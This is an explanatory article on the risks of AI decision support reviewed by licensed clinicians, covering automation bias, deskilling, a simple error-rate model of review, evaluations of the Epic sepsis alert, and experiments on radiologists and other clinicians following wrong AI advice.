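# Risks of AI decision support used by licensed clinicians

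## What clinician-mediated medical AI is and how review can fail

Clinician-mediated medical AI is artificial intelligence whose output reaches a patient only through a licensed clinician, who can accept, change or reject it. It belongs to a broader, older category of software called clinical decision support (CDS), which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a score for the risk of a serious infection. Some CDS follows rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Newer products use large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text, to suggest diagnoses or check a doctor's notes. Regulators, hospitals and developers count on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes. Whether clinicians do so is an empirical question. Early psychological research on how well people catch the mistakes of automated systems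 was mostly in aviation.

### Who sees the output and who decides

In clinician-mediated medical AI, a clinician reviews the system's advice and decides whether to follow it. For example, when a doctor enters a prescription on a hospital computer, an alert may warn that the drug is unsafe for this patient. The doctor then either removes the drug or overrides the alert. An override is a clinician's decision to reject the system's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Patient-facing AI gives its output directly to a patient or caregiver, who may act on it without any medical training. Autonomous medical AI issues a diagnosis or changes treatment before any clinician has reviewed the case. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial of an autonomous system in 900 people with diabetes. The software looked for diabetic eye disease, and no specialist re-read its results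 at the point of care.

The same underlying model could serve in any of these roles, and its role has important consequences. For example, United States law treats software for clinicians differently from software for patients. But the label describes who is supposed to decide, who may not be the one who does. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* illustrates this with an imagined junior doctor in a busy emergency department who follows the department's guideline and consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain. Formally, the system advises and the doctor decides, but if she accepts whatever appears on the screen, the system is effectively autonomous.

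A clinician's licence certifies that she has the training to check an AI's output against the patient's history, examination and blood tests. It also comes with a duty of care, the legal obligation to treat the patient with reasonable skill. The licence makes her personally accountable, so a court or licensing board knows whose decision it was. Sánchez contrasts this with responsibility for an algorithm's output, which is spread across its developers, the institutions that deploy it and the people who use it.

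Accountability might also make people check more carefully, though the evidence is mixed. Goddard's (2012) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, reviewed earlier experiments and found two in which holding people accountable made them more vigilant. In another it made no difference, although participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors.

### Automation bias

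Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output, or on the absence of an alert, despite contrary evidence. It can lead to commission errors, which are acting on incorrect advice from the system, and omission errors, which are missing something because the system did not flag it.

*Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the trade magazine PSQH, describes a clear case of commission error. A nurse took a drug from an automated dispensing cabinet, noticed that the cabinet's screen disagreed with the patient's medication record, and followed the screen. The patient received 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, a heart drug, instead of 300 mg of Dilantin, which prevents seizures, and by the next morning had low blood pressure and a slow pulse. A dispensing cabinet is hardly AI, but clinicians make the same error when they follow an AI recommendation despite having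 seen evidence against it.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment on the omission error. On a simulated hospital system, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed for nine invented patients. Each patient's list contained one drug that the patient should not have been given. Students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts and in 8.3% with correct alerts. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and wrongly flagged a safe one, students missed the dangerous drug in 77.8% of scenarios, far more often than with no alerts, and left out the safe drug in 64.3%.

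The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference built into the system, but most of them still made errors. These were students in a simulation with no real patients, so the percentages should not be applied to a hospital ward. The design also leaves it unclear how much the errors were due to the missing alert for the dangerous drug and how much to the accompanying false alert, which may have distracted the students.

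### From the cockpit to the clinic

Goddard traces the term "automation bias" to a 1999 laboratory study by Skitka and colleagues, who gave students simulated flying tasks. On some of the tasks, students with an unreliable computer aid made more errors than students with no aid. They often followed the aid even when they knew that it was imperfect and other information contradicted it. The researchers' explanation was that people were using automation as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Goddard's examples include the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which she attributes to over-reliance on a faulty radio altimeter.

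Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, in which people pay less attention when monitoring a machine that usually works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and by their account neither training nor instructions prevent it. This weakens the case for relying on a clinician's licence as the safeguard. However, their conclusion about training is somewhat stronger than the rest of the literature supports. Goddard cites one experiment in which training reduced commission errors and another in which it had no effect.

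In a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, described by Goddard, doctors worked through cases with two diagnostic programs. In 12% of cases the program led the doctor to add the correct diagnosis to the list, and in 6% the doctor replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one from the program. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review focused on healthcare, noted that most studies reported better overall performance with decision support but often failed to recognise the new errors that came with it.

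In the studies pooled in Goddard's thesis, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. In the four studies that tracked changes of mind, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Few of the healthcare studies stated how accurate their software was, which makes those rates hard to compare, so Goddard ran an experiment with a fixed accuracy. She gave 26 British general practitioners 20 prescribing scenarios each, with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. The advice raised their share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%, improving the decision in 13.1% of cases and turning a right answer into a wrong one in 5.2%. The study was small and had a poor response rate, but like Friedman's, it found a net gain despite a fair number of new errors.

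### Lost skills and rejected advice

Automation bias affects the clinician's decision in the current case, while deskilling builds up over months. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician once had, after sharing the task with a machine or handing it over. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) describes how people who rely on automated suggestions in diagnosis form fewer hypotheses of their own and test them less thoroughly, so their diagnostic ability weakens from lack of use. Researchers have measured a loss of skill in practice among doctors who perform colonoscopies.

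Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task during training. Van Zyl calls it "inhibition to upskilling" and gives the example of an intern who settles on a diagnosis from the software's recommendation without a thorough examination. Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a trainee, unlike an experienced doctor, has no past performance to compare with the present one.

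Clinicians also reject good advice. Goddard calls these "errors of dismissal" and notes that researchers have studied the underuse of automation far more than its overuse. She writes that clinicians routinely switch off or ignore alarms because the content does not suit the patient or the alarm interrupts their work. The students in the prescribing experiment made a similar error, overriding a correct alert in about one scenario in twelve.

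### Measuring accuracy

How often a clinician sees a false alarm depends on the software's accuracy and on how common the disease is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The eye-disease system in Sánchez's example had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. The table applies those figures, rounded, to a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

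| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 87 | 81 | 168 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 819 | 832 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 87 out of 100, and specificity is 819 out of 900, or 91%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 87 out of 168, or about 52%. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had the disease, the software would flag about 17 people correctly and 88 wrongly at the same sensitivity and specificity, and the positive predictive value would fall to roughly 16%. A clinician who sees about five false alarms for every true one has some reason to start dismissing its alerts.

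To find the 13 people in the bottom row whom the software missed, a reviewer would have to recheck all 832 whom it cleared, and 819 of those checks would find nothing. Few people keep that up for long. This fits a remark in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine labels a case normal.

### A simple model of review

Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, *d* the chance that the clinician catches and corrects a wrong output, and *o* the chance that the clinician wrongly overrides a right one. A wrong decision can then come about in two ways. Either the AI errs and the clinician lets the error pass, which happens in *e*(1 − *d*) of all cases, or the AI is right and the clinician overrules it, which happens in (1 − *e*)*o*. The final error rate is the sum:

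*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

In an invented example, an AI advises a clinician on 1,000 patients and is wrong 10% of the time (*e* = 0.10). The clinician catches 40% of its errors (*d* = 0.40) and wrongly overrides 5% of its right answers (*o* = 0.05). The clinician therefore corrects 40 of the AI's roughly 100 errors, leaving 60, and overrides 45 of its 900 right answers. The result is 105 wrong decisions, a rate of 10.5%. If the clinician working alone would err in 15% of cases, the AI has helped.

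If the AI is wrong twice as often (*e* = 0.20) and everything else stays the same, 120 errors get through and the clinician changes 40 right answers to wrong ones. The resulting error rate is 16%, which is worse than using no software. The software does more harm than good once the AI's error rate exceeds about 18%. A hospital that does not know *e* for its own patients therefore cannot tell whether the software reduces errors or adds them, even if a careful clinician reviews every case.

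The formula can also compare the reviewed AI with the AI alone. In the 10% example, the AI alone would have made 100 errors, and the reviewed AI made 105, because the clinician corrected 40 wrong answers and overturned 45 right ones. Review reduces the AI's error rate only when *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*o*. This becomes harder to achieve as the AI gets more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn. In the 20% example, review improved on the AI alone, correcting 80 wrong answers and overturning 40 right ones, but patients would still have been better off with the clinician alone.

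In practice, *d* varies widely. When the alerts failed in the prescribing experiment, the students caught the dangerous drug 22% of the time, compared with 51% without software. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. That would put *d* at about 75%. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

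The model treats *d* and *o* as fixed, but both change with the clinician's trust in the AI. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are handling several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. Making the AI more accurate can therefore lead clinicians to miss more of its remaining errors, which offsets part of the improvement. In the invented example, halving *e* from 0.10 to 0.05 should lower the final rate from 10.5% to 7.75%, but if the clinician grows more trusting and *d* drops from 0.40 to 0.10, the rate falls only to 9.25%. The added trust would probably lower *o* as well, which would reduce the final rate.

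The effect of workload on automation bias is uncertain. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and time pressure among the conditions that make the bias more likely. But when Lyell and colleagues interrupted some of their students and gave them more complicated patients, neither change had a significant effect on the bias. Perhaps a single interruption in a simulation is too mild to reproduce the demands of a night shift.

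A clinician who has lost some skill catches fewer of the AI's errors, which lowers *d*, and also does worse alone, which raises the 15% used for comparison. After some years, the software could look better by comparison simply because unassisted clinicians had got worse.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. In the first example, the clinician's review corrected 40 errors and introduced 45, leaving five more errors overall. The review would still be very beneficial if the 40 were missed cancers and the 45 were unnecessary repeat blood tests.

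## The Epic sepsis alert in American hospitals

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often cannot tell whether a patient is developing sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that estimates which hospital patients are about to develop it. Its maker, Epic Systems, included the model in its electronic health record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

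Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). It was a regression model, a formula that gives each item in the patient's record a fixed weight and combines them into a score from 0 to 100. The program recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Each health system picks a threshold, and when a patient's score passes it, an alert prompts the clinician to consider treatment (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). A nurse or doctor still has to assess the patient and decide whether to treat.

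A lower alert threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* reported Epic's own early results, in which the model's positive predictive value was 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at 40%. Epic had built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but few outsiders had checked it.

### The Michigan evaluation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 adults during 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC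 of 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, attributed the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. He said in the University of Michigan statement that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted.

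*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when Kamran's team kept only the predictions from before treatment. Jenna Wiens, the Michigan study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics that some of the model's input data probably encoded the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, many of the model's correct alerts were for patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

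The Michigan researchers also examined what would happen if the model alerted staff at a score of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range. The table gives the full counts, calculated from the figures that Wong and colleagues published in 2021.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

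The sensitivity was 33%, the specificity 83% and the positive predictive value 12%. The model would flag about 18 of every 100 hospital stays. Two of those patients would have sepsis and 16 would not. About four other patients would develop sepsis without an alert.

Some of the correct alerts would have come too late to matter, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, which is one in every 38 patients it flagged.

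### What a clinician on the ward can notice

A nurse who answers these alerts will soon learn that about seven in eight are false. She has no similar way to learn about missed cases, because a patient who develops sepsis without an alert looks the same on her screen as the 29,775 who never developed it. She may eventually recognise the illness, but nothing prompts her to count the missing alert as a failure of the software. If she takes the absence of an alert as reassurance, as the students in the prescribing experiment seem to have done, she may recognise the illness later than she would have without the software.

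Calibration is even harder to judge from the bedside. A model is well calibrated if its stated risks match what happens, so that sepsis develops in about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk. Suppose sepsis develops in only 10 of every 100, so that the scores are twice as high as they should be. A doctor who has seen ten such patients, one of whom developed sepsis, cannot detect the error, however carefully she reviews each case. That result has a 39% chance if the true risk is 10% and a 27% chance if it is 20%. The error would be obvious over 1,000 patients, with about 100 cases instead of 200, but no single doctor keeps that tally.

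False alarms also cause alert fatigue, a decline in clinicians' attention to alerts after they have seen too many that did not matter. At the Michigan threshold, the model would have flagged about 22 patients a day, fewer than three of whom had sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right about seven times in eight, so she learns from experience to dismiss them, even when the patient has sepsis. Wong and colleagues inferred this burden from the number of alerts and did not measure attention. According to Healthcare Innovation, clinicians who assessed patients each time the score passed 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, which a busy ward would probably struggle to keep up for long.

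### Cost in place of illness

A model can also accurately predict the wrong thing. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues published an audit of a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the sickest patients, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

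Two hypothetical patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the second woman as less in need of help. A doctor who checks her score against her record will probably find nothing wrong, since the score looks plausible and the diagnoses are correct. The fault can be found only by comparing how sick patients of different races are at the same score.

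Sánchez calls this kind of error "proxy-label misspecification", meaning the developers trained the software on a poor stand-in for what they wanted to know. Epic made a similar mistake when it used billing codes and clinicians' actions to define sepsis. In both cases the fault was in the choice of training data, which the clinician using the score never sees.

### Epic's reply and the second version

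Epic disputed the Michigan findings in a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before using the model and had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would suit ward doctors and nurses. Epic also argued that the model was meant to find patients who were hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

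The last point is fair, since 183 patients is a lot if earlier treatment would have helped them. The threshold argument is weaker, because raising the threshold would have reduced the false alarms but increased the share of missed cases, which was already two-thirds. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds, so the figure of 0.63 does not depend on the choice of 6.

In 2022 Epic released a second version that replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees and let each health system retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the new version to their own data. The new version performed better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82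 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly twice the original's 7% to 14%.

That still leaves between three and seven false alarms for every true one. The ratio is much worse for staff who need to know whether a patient will become septic in the next 12 hours, because they would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

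Many hospitals try to limit the burden by silencing further alerts on a patient for several hours after the first. In a preprint, Tuttle and colleagues simulated this using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and Epic's standard model, without local retraining. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. Judged hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one. Silencing alerts for eight hours reduced the AUC to 0.53, close to chance. According to the researchers, this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, which silences the correct alert hours later.

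### Alerts and patient outcomes

Better predictions help patients only if someone acts on them in time and the action works. Giannini and colleagues (2019) found that a different machine-learning sepsis alert slightly increased the use of blood tests and intravenous fluids but made no significant difference to deaths.

Dutta and colleagues identify only one study that suggests the Epic model improves outcomes. In it, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital switched on the alert than before. This is probably the South Carolina study that Epic cited in its defence in 2021. Dutta and colleagues consider it highly prone to bias, because it relied on billing codes and because a campaign against sepsis leads staff to detect milder cases. For example, if 10 of 50 known sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then find 50 more patients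 with mild cases, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 10% even though the number of deaths is the same.

The evidence is more encouraging for some other conditions. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes a study of 6,848 pneumonia patients in the United States in which decision support was followed by a 38% reduction in deaths within 30 days. The review found a clear difference between tools that hospitals had built into their routines and those that only displayed alerts. This suggests a sepsis alert might do more good if it started a fixed process, such as a nurse's assessment, though the pneumonia result cannot prove this.

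The software can also help only if clinicians keep using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week prospective trial of SHAKED, a system that uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. If that rate held steady, a doctor who consulted it for half her patients at the start of an eight-hour shift would consult it for about 7% by the end.

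Yesil blames fatigue, though it is hard to separate that from a busier department or novelty wearing off using these figures. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the system, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In July, Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) had reported larger effects claimed by the developers, who said SHAKED had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes.

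### What a hospital can check

A hospital can find many of these faults before any clinician sees an alert. In a silent trial, the software scores real patients in the background, and staff later compare the scores with what happened to the patients. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, over 198,494 encounters in 2024. A threshold of 9 would catch 82% of sepsis cases but flag one patient in five, and only 11% of those flagged would have sepsis. At every threshold, at least half of the alerts would have been wrong. A score of 60 also did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, though a doctor could easily have assumed it did. The model performed best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care.

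Results are easier to trust when the scores are hidden from clinicians. Clinicians who see an alert may order a blood culture and antibiotics because of it, and those orders are part of the standard research definition of sepsis, so the alert can help create the evidence that it was correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study, since its four health systems were already using the new version, though sepsis rates there did not rise after its introduction.

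Testing the software on a hospital's own patients (local validation) also shows where to set the alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and the lower number of alerts might have looked like an improvement.

The same study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the new version is unreliable in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Even with a well-chosen threshold, a model that catches 60% of the remaining cases gives a usable warning for only about 42% of all cases.

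Performance can also change after launch as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Dutta and colleagues looked for this drift by recalculating the model's accuracy every week. They found none in about five and a half months, which is reassuring, but the period was short. Sánchez cites the 2021 Michigan study as a case in which calibration decayed without anyone noticing in routine use. But that study covered less than a year, so it cannot show whether the calibration had decayed or had been poor from the start.

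All this takes staff and money. An editorial published with the Michigan study argued that health systems must employ data scientists who can evaluate such models, Fierce Healthcare reported. The choice of sepsis definition can also make the software look more accurate. Researchers applied three accepted definitions to the same encounters at Mass General Brigham, and the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

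Hospital checks can also miss sepsis cases, because most definitions of sepsis depend partly on what clinicians did. If a patient had sepsis but no one ordered cultures or antibiotics, the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues would have counted her as not having it. The researchers found no sign that the model worked unusually well or badly for any race, sex or age group. But if doctors were slower to suspect sepsis in some groups, any cases they missed would also be missing from that comparison.

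## AI in breast screening and other image reading

In experiments, even experienced radiologists often went along with an AI's wrong advice or missed cancers that the software had missed. Image reading should be one of the easier places for clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes, because a radiologist can look for cancer in the same mammogram (breast X-ray) that the software analysed, whereas a nurse whose patient triggers no sepsis alert has nothing to check. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, however, radiologists who worked with AI found more cancers than those who worked without it.

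### Wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal breast to a probable cancer and guides follow-up care. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions, making the first 10 right to win the radiologists' trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

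The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The years of experience are averages from *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report in the radiology news outlet AuntMinnie.

| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
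| Moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Dratsch had expected AI bias to make the less experienced radiologists less accurate but was surprised that it affected the experts too, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America. The least experienced were the most likely to follow an AI suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

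The last column gives a rough estimate of *d*, the chance that a clinician catches a wrong output. The simulated AI was right in 70% of the 40 test cases. Very experienced radiologists using it were right in about 71% of cases and inexperienced ones in about 62%, so review by an inexperienced radiologist gave less accurate results than the AI alone.

These percentages compare mammograms that had right AI suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not reading with and without AI. If the 12 misleading cases happened to be harder to read than the other 28, that explains part of the fall in accuracy. A wrong category also does not always matter to the patient, since categories 1 and 2 both mean that the radiologist suspects no cancer.

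### Cancers that the software leaves unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial product, Lunit's computer-aided detection (CADe) software, which marks suspicious areas in a medical image for a clinician to inspect. The software scores each area from 0 to 100, and the researchers displayed every mark that scored at least 10. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without the software. Six weeks later they read the same cases with it, while a camera tracked their eyes.

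The researchers had deliberately included many cases the software had got wrong. Of the 40 women with cancer, the AI had missed 14. On those 14 cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI (about ten cancers found) and 39% with it (five or six).

This is an omission error, and the eye-tracking gives some idea of how it happens. When the AI had missed the cancer, readers paused to look at particular spots less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47 without AI. Taib and colleagues attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" (quoted in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). Correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the images.

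But the change in gaze amounts to less than one fewer pause over a 25-second reading, which seems too little to explain why readers missed nearly half the cancers they had found without the software. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. A radiologist often sees a faint shadow that could be a tumour or normal tissue, and she is more likely to judge an unmarked shadow normal if she believes the software usually marks tumours.

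The readers did better with AI on the 14 cases in which the software had marked something in a healthy breast. Their specificity on these rose from 21% to 39%, meaning they wrongly recalled about 61% of the women for more tests instead of 79%. Hall thinks this shows that radiologists are suitably sceptical of the marks, but they may equally have been trusting the scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three marks, with low scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers flagged something on it without AI, and only two did with it. If the low scores reassured them, then trusting the software spared some healthy women a recall, even though it also made the readers miss cancers.

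The researchers advised developers to set their thresholds so that the software misses as few cancers as possible without adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. As with the sepsis alerts, these aims conflict unless the software becomes more accurate.

The study was a small pilot, and its readers had little experience of working with AI. Laboratory studies can also favour the software. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and told the two groups apart more accurately with a commercial AI than without it. RSNA reports no evidence that their average sensitivity or specificity differed with and without AI.

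### Whether experience protects

In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

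In both of those experiments the AI pointed to something that an expert could examine and disagree with. The readers Taib and colleagues tested were also experienced, but they still missed many of the cancers that the software had not marked. Perhaps experience helps more with judging a mark than with finding a cancer that has none. An expert who has seen thousands of harmless bulges can recognise another one, but when a mark is missing she has nothing in particular to judge. The evidence for this is thin, since no one has tested both errors on the same readers at different levels of experience.

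A much larger experiment suggests that experience makes people more accurate before they see AI advice, but not much harder to mislead. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. Participants judged whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection or had fluid behind the eardrum. They then saw the same pictures with probabilities from an invented AI, which were highest for the right diagnosis in 18 pictures and for a wrong one in three.

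| Clinical experience | AI right: accuracy without and with AI | AI wrong: accuracy without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| 5 years or less | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

Hedman and colleagues concluded that the AI misled less experienced participants more often. This is true in relative terms, at least for the students, who lost about half of their accuracy on the misleading pictures, while the most experienced doctors lost about a third. In absolute terms, the most experienced doctors had the largest drop of any group, 20 percentage points, because they started with higher accuracy, and they still ended with the highest accuracy.

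Across all groups, participants correctly diagnosed a misleading picture 322 times before seeing the AI's answer. In 174 of those cases (54%), they changed to a wrong diagnosis after seeing it. Overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75% because the AI was wrong on only three pictures.

The table also shows why a baseline reading without AI matters. Before seeing any advice, participants were right on only 41% of the pictures later shown with wrong advice, compared with 67% of the others. If only the second round had been measured, the whole gap between 83% and 25% would have been attributed to the AI, although almost half of it was there from the start. The mammograms that Dratsch and colleagues paired with wrong advice may also have been harder to read to begin with.

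The second round followed immediately after the first, so participants may have remembered some of their answers. That would probably have made them stick to their first diagnosis and made the AI look less influential than it was.

### How far readers move toward the AI

Eardrum diagnoses and BI-RADS categories are all-or-nothing choices, so they hide smaller shifts in opinion that percentage estimates show. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate beside each image.

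The usual measure of such shifts is the weight of advice. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight is:

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved 54%.

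The pathologists gave their own earlier estimate slightly more weight than the AI's, even when the researchers limited their time. The paper calls the AI's influence an anchoring effect, a bias toward a number that someone has just seen. But averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, and the experts' overall performance improved. Averaging does harm when the AI's estimate is far off, because it moves the pathologist's estimate a long way in the wrong direction.

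In about 7% of cases, wrong advice overturned a correct assessment. That is close to the 6% to 11% in the older studies Goddard reviewed. Some of those reversals would probably have happened anyway, since experts who estimate a percentage twice, two weeks apart, seldom give exactly the same answer. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but did not make the reversals more common. That may help explain why studies of workload disagree, since a study that only counts errors would miss the effect.

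Clinicians may be no more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine than from a colleague. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021) in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If so, telling clinicians to distrust computers would not address the underlying problem, which is seeing someone else's answer before settling on their own. Screening programmes have traditionally dealt with this by having a second person read the image.

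### The MASAI trial

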